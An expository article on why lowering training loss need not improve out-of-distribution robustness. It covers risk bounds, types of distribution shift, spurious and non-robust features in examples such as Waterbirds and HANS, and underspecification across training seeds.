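# Training Loss and Out-of-Distribution Robustness: Why Lowering One Need Not Improve the Other

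## Training loss, generalisation and distribution shift

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that builds a predictor from examples with known answers. To build a spam filter, for example, someone labels a few thousand emails as spam or not spam, then runs an algorithm that adjusts a model until its predictions mostly agree with the labels. The emails are the inputs, and the model is a function from inputs to labels. People need the filter to sort new mail, perhaps for a user whose mail looks nothing like the labelled emails. Training lowers the average error on the labelled examples, but whether it also lowers the error on a different kind of data depends partly on which regularities in the examples the model relies on.

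### Loss, risk and empirical risk minimisation

A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each pair of prediction and true label. The simplest one is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ, so that the average loss is the error rate. Neural networks usually train on a smoother substitute, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The training loss, or empirical risk, of a model f on n examples is the average

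R_train(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The designer of the filter cares instead about the expected risk R_P(f), the average loss over the whole probability distribution P from which the examples came, including emails that P could have produced but did not. Nobody can compute R_P, because nobody knows P. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the standard alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is to choose the model with the lowest R_train and expect its R_P to be close to the lowest available. Least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM. Ordinary neural network training is too, more or less, since its optimisation pressure (the push that training exerts on the model's parameters) is towards whatever lowers R_train.

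The law of large numbers justifies this substitution for a single model fixed in advance, since the average loss on n independent examples from P approaches R_P(f) as n grows. ERM is harder to justify because the algorithm picks the model after seeing the data, and among many candidates a few will fit by luck. Vapnik therefore required the empirical risk to converge to the expected risk uniformly over the whole set of candidate models, a condition he stressed is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of n to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. When that ratio is small, even zero training error, in Vapnik's words, "does not guarantee a small probability of error".

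Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds of this kind can be valid but numerically loose for large modern networks. That looseness concerns how quickly R_train approaches R_P. The bounds also assume that past and future examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If future mail comes from a different distribution, the law of large numbers still holds for the training examples and their average loss still converges to the risk on P, but P no longer describes the mail the filter receives.

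### Splitting the error on new data

Q is the distribution at the time of use. Data from P are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are an ID test. Requests from ordinary users are an OOD test, even if they differ only in word frequencies or sentence length.

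Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives an identity that holds for every model:

R_Q(f) = R_train(f) + [R_P(f) − R_train(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap and the last is the shift gap. If an email filter misclassifies 1% of its training emails, 3% of all mail of the same kind and 12% of a new user's mail, the 12% error rate is the sum of 1 point of training error, 2 points of generalisation gap and 9 points of shift gap.

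Overfitting is a large generalisation gap, and the classical remedies reduce it. Vapnik reported a neural network that read handwritten and printed digits from a US postal database with 5.1% error when trained by plain ERM. Versions that also limited the model's flexibility had errors of 4.1% and 3.95%. Training on more examples from P shrinks the same gap, and a held-out set (examples from P not used in training) measures it. Neither measures the shift gap. Retraining the spam filter on ten times as much of the old mail might raise or lower its error on the new user's mail, and the old mail could not be used to tell which. The shift gap can also be negative, when the new data are easier.

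Small differences in the data can be enough to open a shift gap. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected images from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and had workers on the same crowdsourcing platform check them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best model on the original ImageNet test set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

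Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was sampling error, but this was too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 new images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. The second was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over years of reuse. Later models, which had more tuning behind them, should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than earlier ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions, with the new images slightly harder even though the team had tried to avoid a shift. When the team kept only the easiest images from its candidate pool, it recovered the old accuracies almost exactly. This argument by elimination requires comparing many models, because nobody can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of shift in a single model.

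### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and researchers usually name distribution shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation P(y|x) from input to label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians. New combinations of familiar parts are also covariate shift if the labelling rule stays the same.

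In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of genuine mail. It misclassifies 2.6% of messages for a user whose mail is one-fifth spam, but 4.4% for a user with a public address whose mail is four-fifths spam, even though both receive the same kinds of spam and genuine mail.

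In *concept shift*, the relation P(y|x) changes. For example, one user reports every supermarket offer as spam and another reads them all. The first user's labels for these offers are then wrong for the second user, which is worse than having too few labels.

Zhao adds *subpopulation shift*, where the task stays the same but the mixture of groups changes, as when a hospital starts to admit many more elderly patients. Real shifts tend to mix these types, and the type can depend on the model's input. For example, a pharmacist's legitimate mail is full of drug names. For a spam filter that receives the full text, this may be only an unusual mix of messages. If the filter receives only word counts, the same counts may mean spam for one person and work for another, which makes the shift a concept shift.

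Each name implies an assumption about what has stayed the same, and Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to use the name without checking whether that assumption is plausible. Sometimes the training data can't be used to check it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the relation between input and label under P is mathematically arbitrary for inputs that never occur in training. If no training email is in Finnish, P does not determine the probability that a given Finnish email is spam, so the question of whether the rule has "changed" for Finnish email has no answer.

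### Robustness to a stated set of shifts

OOD robustness is low risk on every distribution in a stated set of possible shifts. Formally, for a set 𝒬 of distributions, the quantity to keep small is the worst case

R_OOD(f) = the supremum of R_Q(f) over all Q in 𝒬.

Worst-case error can be much higher than average error. If a mail filter misclassifies 2% of the mail for each of nine users and 40% for a tenth user, its average error across the ten users is 5.8%, but its worst-case error is 40%.

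The definition has to include the set 𝒬, because no model is robust to everything. If 𝒬 contains both P and a copy of P with every label reversed, a filter that errs on 2% of the first errs on 98% of the second, and every filter errs on at least 50% of one of them. Zhao proves a similar limit for a more realistic case, in which a region of inputs, such as the Finnish mail, has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q. Two worlds could give every Finnish email opposite labels and agree about all other mail. The training data would be identical in both, so the algorithm would have no basis for producing a different filter in each. Any filter it produced would get each Finnish email wrong in exactly one of the worlds, so in at least one world it would get half or more of them wrong, and more data from P would not change this.

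Arjovsky concludes that OOD generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions about the task, and he describes his thesis as "a quest for assumptions". Choosing 𝒬 is part of making those assumptions. The goal is impossible if 𝒬 is too wide, but a model tested on too narrow a set may pass every test and then fail under an important shift that 𝒬 leaves out.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a modest set of assumptions can buy. Their result covers classification with two labels. For every model h in a class H of candidates,

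R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(h) is the error on the training distribution, which ordinary training tries to reduce.

The distance d(P, Q) compares only the inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some share of inputs under P and some share under Q, and the distance is twice the largest difference between these shares over all pairs of models. It leaves out differences between P and Q that cannot affect how models in H disagree. Because it doesn't use labels, it can be estimated from unlabelled samples. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be calculated from the error of a classifier that distinguishes old emails from new ones, with a lower error giving a larger distance.

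The best joint error λ is the smallest sum of R_P and R_Q that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both distributions, so choosing one with low training loss will not give a good model for Q.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On data from Q, h can err only where h* errs or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement under Q exceeds their rate under P by at most ½ d(P, Q). Under P, they can disagree only where one of them errs, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

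Suppose two users receive exactly the same mix of mail but disagree about how to label 30% of it. The distance is zero, but λ is at least 0.30, and every filter errs on at least 15% of the mail for at least one of the users. Matching the inputs does not help when the labels conflict. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds this limit across this whole family of bounds.

The bound has weaknesses as a guide to practice. It is an upper limit, so a large right-hand side does not show that a model will fail. Computing λ requires labels from Q, which are usually unavailable, so in applications people assume that λ is small. Another version of the bound replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, but Chen and Xia show that this difference is undefined when the inputs under P and Q do not overlap. They instead pair each old input mainly with nearby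 new ones and compare the labels within each pair. The resulting bound depends on how sharply the model's output can change between neighbouring inputs, so it is loose for models whose output changes abruptly.

In the Ben-David bound, d(P, Q) and λ are the same for every model in the class H. Two models in H with the same R_P therefore get the same guarantee, even if one does well on Q and the other fails badly.

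### Level, ranking and component claims

People who say that low training loss does not bring robustness may mean any of three things.

The *level claim* is that low training loss does not guarantee low OOD loss. The Finnish emails prove this as a matter of logic, but the claim is informative only for a stated set of realistic shifts. It would fail for that set if every model with low training loss also had low worst-case loss over the set. The drop that Recht and colleagues measured supports the claim, and their models had high accuracy on held-out images, which is a stricter test than low training loss.

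The *ranking claim* is that, of two models, the one with the lower training or ID loss may have the higher OOD loss. It matters more than the level claim to anyone choosing between models, because a drop that is equal for all of them does not change the choice. Evidence against the ranking claim would be many models keeping the same order from P to Q over the shifts in question. Recht and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. The ImageNet model that ranked first on the old test set ranked third on the new one, and the fourth ranked first, but both scored 72.2% on the new set, and the order further down hardly changed. Their shift was mild, so the result does not by itself extend to harsher shifts. It does show that the level claim can hold even when the ranking barely changes.

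The *component claim* is that the components of a model that lower its training loss may not be the ones that lower its OOD loss. A component is any identifiable part of the model, such as a layer, a subnetwork or a feature (a quantity computed from the input that the model can use for its prediction). One example is a spurious feature, such as a word that marks spam in the training mail but ordinary newsletters elsewhere. To test the claim, a researcher can disable one component at a time and record how much the loss rises on data from P and on data from Q. If the components that matter most on P are regularly the ones that matter most on Q, that is evidence against the claim. Evidence for it would be components whose removal raises the loss on P but lowers it on Q, or hardly affects the loss on P but greatly affects it on Q. A known problem with the test is that two components may do the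 same job, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

A stable ranking of models would not refute the component claim. If every model relies on the same misleading word, all of them lose accuracy when the word's meaning changes, but their ranking can stay the same.

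## Features that lower training loss and fail after a shift

Some misleading features are accidents of a small training set. If the word "invoice" appears in most of the spam only because the sample was unlucky, training on a few thousand more emails from the same source will correct the filter. More data from that source does not help when the word really is more common in its spam than in its legitimate email. The word then carries information about the label, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data from P should give it some weight, and the filter fails only when the source changes.

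### A linear example

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that can be solved by hand. The task is to predict Y = X₁ + E, where X₁ is an input and E is noise. A second input, X₂ = Y + N, is a noisy reading of Y. X₁, E and N are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. Let X₁ and E have variance 4, N have variance 1, and the loss be squared error.

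With X₁ alone, the best prediction of Y is X₁. The error that remains is E, which has a mean square of 4.

X₂ helps because X₂ − X₁ = E + N, so the difference between the two inputs is a noisy measurement of exactly the part of Y that X₁ misses. The best estimate of E from E + N multiplies it by Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(N)) = 4/5. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives the least-squares predictor

Ŷ = X₁ + 0.8(X₂ − X₁) = 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂.

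Its error is E − 0.8(E + N) = 0.2E − 0.8N, with a mean square of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. The calculation uses the true variances rather than sample estimates, so ERM would converge to this predictor as the data grew. No nonlinear predictor has a lower mean squared error, because the variables are Gaussian.

Now suppose that at deployment X₂ = −Y + N and everything else stays the same. The error of the same predictor becomes

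Y − 0.2X₁ − 0.8(−Y + N) = 1.6X₁ + 1.8E − 0.8N,

with a mean square of 2.56 × 4 + 3.24 × 4 + 0.64 = 23.84. The error of X₁ alone is still 4. Even a constant prediction of zero would have an error of only 8, the variance of Y.

The input that cut the training error fivefold, from 4 to 0.8, therefore causes the failure. This example has no generalisation gap, so the whole increase of 23.04 is shift gap. The ranking of the two predictors reverses between P and Q, which illustrates the ranking claim. The example also passes the test for the component claim, because deleting the X₂ term and keeping 0.2X₁ gives an error of 6.56 on both distributions, up from 0.8 on P and down from 23.84 on Q.

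Reversing the sign is a harsh shift, but a milder one also makes the point. If X₂ became pure noise, unrelated to Y, the error would be 7.2. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any equation for X₂, including one that sets it to a constant one million. Over that set of shifts, X₁ alone is the only linear predictor whose worst-case error stays finite.

Comparing data from several sources can reveal that X₂ is the unreliable input, but a single pooled dataset cannot. If X₁ and E have variance σ², the weight on X₂ in a regression on both inputs is σ²/(σ² + 1). For the two values in the original example, σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the weight is 10/11 and 20/21. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 for every source. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training method, invariant risk minimisation, on this kind of stability.

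The same is true of classification. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) study a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and shifts the mean of two groups of Gaussian features. The "invariant" features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation for the "environmental" features varies. The classifier with the lowest error on P weights each feature by its mean shift divided by its variance, so it uses every environmental feature that is informative on P.

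For example, suppose the labels y = 1 and y = −1 are equally common, and there are two features, an invariant one with mean y and an environmental one with mean 2y, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best classifier that uses both features misclassifies 1.3% of cases, and the best one that uses only the invariant feature misclassifies 15.9%. If the environmental feature's mean changes to −2y, the first classifier's error rate rises to 91%, while the second's stays at 15.9%.

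Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" for such features, because a feature caused by the label is genuinely linked to it. This is why the definition of a spurious feature used so far depends only on whether the feature's relation to the label can change. X₂ meets this definition even though Y causes it.

### Waterbirds and chest tubes

The standard image counterpart is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took a collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird, cut out the birds, and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the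 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on all four combinations. The team computed average accuracy by weighting each combination by its share of the training set, so the average reflects in-distribution accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, by ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. They used the same procedure on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

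Waterbirds matches the linear example only in part. In the linear example, X₁ cannot reveal E, so X₂ supplies information that nothing else does. In Waterbirds, a clear photograph of a pelican usually shows enough to identify it as a waterbird, so an ideal classifier would have little use for the background. The background becomes useful when a model cannot recognize the birds perfectly. The way networks are trained can also lead them to learn spurious features that add no information.

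Two restricted models from the same experiments come closer to that situation. An ERM network with a strong penalty on large weights could no longer fit all the training data. It classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in the worst group, and its test accuracy was 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. An ERM network trained for a single pass through the data had test accuracies of 93.8% and 6.7%. This is close to a rule that uses only the background, which would score 95% on average and 0% on both rare groups. A network could still recognize the birds under the strong penalty, since one trained to lower the loss of its worst group (group DRO) reached 84.6% accuracy on that group.

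The designers of Waterbirds chose the 95%, but the structure of the linear example also arises in medical data without anyone arranging it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the label, like X₂, and is easier to see than the collapse. The patients who most need the network have not yet been diagnosed, so they have no tube.

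### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image networks also use predictive features that, unlike backgrounds and chest tubes, people cannot see. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a model's prediction. In terms of OOD robustness, the set 𝒬 contains every distribution that an adversary can produce by changing each image by at most a small amount ε.

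Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is *ρ-useful* for a positive number ρ if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

so f correlates with the label. It is *γ-robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the adversary can make to each input:

E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ above zero, but does not satisfy the second for any γ ≥ 0.

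A linear feature f(x) = w · x can be both predictive and fragile. If an adversary may change each pixel value by up to ε, the worst change lowers the feature's correlation with the label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum can be large for a feature that puts a small weight on each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. If the correlation is 0.6 and the adversary can lower it by 1, it falls to −0.4, and the feature then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalise the feature for this, because the training loss depends on the original correlation of 0.6 and not on the correlation after an attack.

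To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to classify images using only those features. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. For example, a slightly altered photo of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered test images with correct labels.

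When they chose target classes at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. They also ran a version in which all images of a class received the same wrong label. The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly in training, so a network that relied on it would get almost every test image wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have followed the invisible features on many images.

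In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether visible features could explain these scores. A small alteration towards "cat" might add a faint trace of ordinary cat features, and with random targets nothing would counteract it. A linear model that used only ten provably robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target data, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule data. Robust features may therefore account for part of the 63.3%, but they do not explain the 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to rule out this explanation.

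Some adversarial examples do not work through predictive features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that changed one network's prediction while ten others, trained from different random starting points, kept the correct label. These alterations changed a newly trained network's prediction to the target class only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the usual method. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, accuracy on the original test set was 2.5%, against 23.7% with the usual method. Such examples exploit a quirk of one network and contain nothing that another network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that features were the only cause.

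Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this mixture by comparing how four other copies of a network respond to an image before and after an attack. If the copies' outputs change too, the attack has probably altered a feature of the data. They found that very small alterations often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly manipulate predictive features.

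Crawford and colleagues also weakened a companion result, in which ordinary training on a "robust" dataset had seemed to produce a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had built the dataset by keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Adversarial training uses images altered by an adversary, so a feature lowers the loss only if it survives the alteration. In the replication, a network given ordinary training on the robust dataset had 2.0% accuracy at a standard attack strength, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The dataset also still contained non-robust features, so filtering them out of the data is harder than showing that they are predictive.

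Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that non-robust features should be called "useful". They trained networks on robust-only and non-robust-only versions of CIFAR-10 using four methods, three of which learn without labels. They fitted a linear probe, a linear classifier on the network's frozen internal features, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained from the original images. In the worst of the four methods, the robust version gave 79.1% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version gave 30.7%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts for one kind of training. That description seems right, but it is compatible with the claim that these features lower an ordinary classifier's loss, and a shortcut tied to one training task is a good candidate for a feature that fails elsewhere.

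None of this shows that non-robust features fail under shifts that no adversary designed. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested that on five medical image tasks. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features, on the original test images and on versions with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar corruptions. Two of the tasks, classifying tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST), gave these accuracies, averaged over the classes:

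| Task and network | Original test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarially trained | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarially trained | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across five tasks, discouraging a network from using non-robust features lowered its performance on the original images by 2 to 12 points. On most tasks, it raised performance on the corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was a pneumonia task, where the ordinary network also did better on the corrupted images.

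These results are good evidence for the ranking claim but somewhat weaker evidence for the component claim, because adversarial training changes a whole network rather than disabling identified features. However, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests that this happens because each feature an adversary can flip adds to the loss. The corruptions are also artificial, and one would expect blur and noise to destroy faint pixel patterns. Mouton and colleagues used small, low-resolution images and did not test images from another hospital.

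### When the spurious feature keeps working

If X₂ = Y + N still holds at deployment, dropping X₂ raises the error from 0.8 to 4 and gains nothing. The feature and the training data are the same as in the case where X₂ caused the failure, and only the deployment data differ.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the stated set 𝒬, not on the feature alone. X₂ is spurious if 𝒬 includes distributions in which its relationship to Y reverses, but it is a core feature if X₂ = Y + N holds throughout 𝒬. Similarly, the chest tube is a bad guide for finding undiagnosed patients, but it could be a good one for sorting an archive of images from patients who have already had treatment.

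X₂ is still worth using after its relation to Y has lost two-thirds of its strength. If X₂ = cY + N at deployment, the error of the trained predictor is 7.2 − 11.52c + 5.12c², which is below 4 for c between about 0.32 and 1.93. If instead the relation either holds exactly or reverses completely, using X₂ gives the lower expected error as long as the probability of a reversal is below about 14%. A designer who cares about the worst case in 𝒬 would drop X₂ even if a reversal were much less likely than that.

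*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark that tests image classifiers on spurious correlations, points out that people also use context. It counts a spurious feature as harmful only when the feature alone is enough for a classifier to predict a class whose object is not in the image. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applies the same criterion to ImageNet, where a bird feeder can be enough for the prediction "hummingbird". Such a feature need not lower test accuracy if the test photographs of feeders usually include the bird, but it may still cause strange errors when the classifier is deployed.

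In the datasets that researchers use to study shifts, correlations often persist after the shift. According to Stanford HAI, Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo found that on many benchmarks for generalisation to new domains, models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. They reasonably consider such benchmarks unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The finding also means that removing every suspicious feature would have helped little on those benchmarks.

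Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature does not predict the label at all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for linear regression with more parameters than training examples, including on balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the inductive bias of such models, meaning whatever leads training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Experiments on toxic comments and celebrity faces gave similar results for nonlinear models. Removing one spurious feature could also make a model more susceptible to others. However, a method that Khani and Liang call robust self-training removed the feature without lowering overall accuracy.

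## Why equal training loss does not settle behaviour on new data

In the linear example, minimising the loss on enough data gives nearly the same predictor every time. But in large neural networks, many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with similar error on held-out data from P. This is a problem for robustness when those models behave differently on data from Q.

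### The argument from the loss

The argument has three premises:

1. The training loss depends on a model only through its outputs on the training inputs.
2. Many models that the procedure could return have equally low loss there.
3. Some of those models disagree on other inputs.

If all three hold, something other than the training loss determines which model the procedure returns, and therefore how that model behaves on new data.

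Premise 1 follows from the formula for R_train, which contains only the labels and the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). For large networks, the other two premises follow from a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*. A two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points that are each described by d numbers. For 4,000 training emails described by 1,000 numbers each, 9,000 parameters are enough. A network with 9,200 parameters can fit those 4,000 labels and any labels for 100 more emails. So for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new emails, some network of this size produces those labels and has zero training error.

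The theorem also applies to new emails from the old source, and trained networks usually do well on those. The existence of bad solutions therefore does not show that training finds them. A held-out set reveals networks that often fail on inputs from P, but not networks that fail only on inputs P never produces, such as the Finnish emails.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a training set of cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel happens to be red every time. One network identifies the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. Another does so when the pixel is red but swaps the two labels when it is yellow. The two networks have the same training loss, and the second rule is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the first, yet they give opposite answers for every photograph with a yellow top-left pixel. Nobody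 expects a real network to learn the second rule, but Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even in this simple case, explaining why requires some account of the learning method's inductive bias.

### One hundred runs of BERT

Experiments can test whether real training procedures produce models that disagree after a distribution shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model trained on unlabelled text, 100 times on the same labelled dataset, MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

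McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that separates knowledge of syntax from three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails anything made up of its own words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing on HANS would give 50% accuracy.

| Test examples | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
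|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MNLI, any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, and all 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong. The runs were also fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS. Their scores varied widely in the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut fails, though even there every run failed on passive sentences. Most runs scored below chance in this category, so nearly all of them had learned the shortcut to some degree, and the random choices affected how much they relied on it.

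McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where a run ends up. Later work by Juneja and colleagues is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they divided the same 100 models by success on the word-overlap examples and by basin, a region of low loss separated from others by higher loss, and found essentially the same two groups. This result shows where those runs ended up, but it does not predict which basin a new run will reach.

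Some of the spread between runs comes from the finite size of test sets, since each run gets different borderline examples right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures this for 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT model on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. A one-point gap between two runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the 50-point gap on HANS is much too large to explain this way.

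### Shared failures and failures that depend on the seed

D'Amour and colleagues use the spread between runs to separate two causes of OOD failure. In a *structural* failure, the best predictor on P has to use a feature that fails on Q, as in the linear example, so all well-trained copies should show the same defect. In an *underspecified* failure, some model with near-optimal error on P also does well on Q, but nothing in the training procedure favours that model.

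Their test is to retrain a model many times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices), and compare how much accuracy varies on held-out data and on a "stress test" of shifted data. Across 50 copies of ResNet-50, the image network used for Waterbirds, accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the original images barely predicted accuracy on the corrupted ones, so picking the copy with the best held-out accuracy would have been little better than picking at random. Every confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

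All the copies shared most of the 56-point drop, but this does not prove a structural conflict. Changing the seed varies only one of the factors that the training loss does not determine. The architecture or the optimiser may still lead every run to the same poor solution, even if better solutions with equal loss exist.

The medical test used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 10 copies with different random initial weights and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but sample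 size probably does not explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one.

A similar test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Only one of the four skin types showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). If the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme more than one time in ten. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

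### What the training data cannot identify

Retraining shows that a procedure is underspecified, but it cannot show which copy's predictions on Q are correct. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of *identifiability*, asking whether data from one region determine how the underlying process continues outside it.

Two identical networks were trained to predict sin x for x between −π and π. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had a relative error of 0.3% on the training interval. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The second network had an advantage because its input included sin x, the value it had to predict. But a polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1% of the sine on the training interval and diverges rapidly from it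 outside. If the data had come from that polynomial, the second network's error outside the interval would have been 99.8%.

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can learn from such data. Suppose two candidate processes differ by δ on the training distribution (as a root mean square), and someone has n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Any rule for deciding which process produced the data is right, in the less favourable of the two cases, with probability at most

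Φ(√n · δ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 52% for 100 observations and 69% for 10,000. It applies to training loss and to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. If the two processes agree exactly on the training inputs, the limit stays at 50% however large n becomes.

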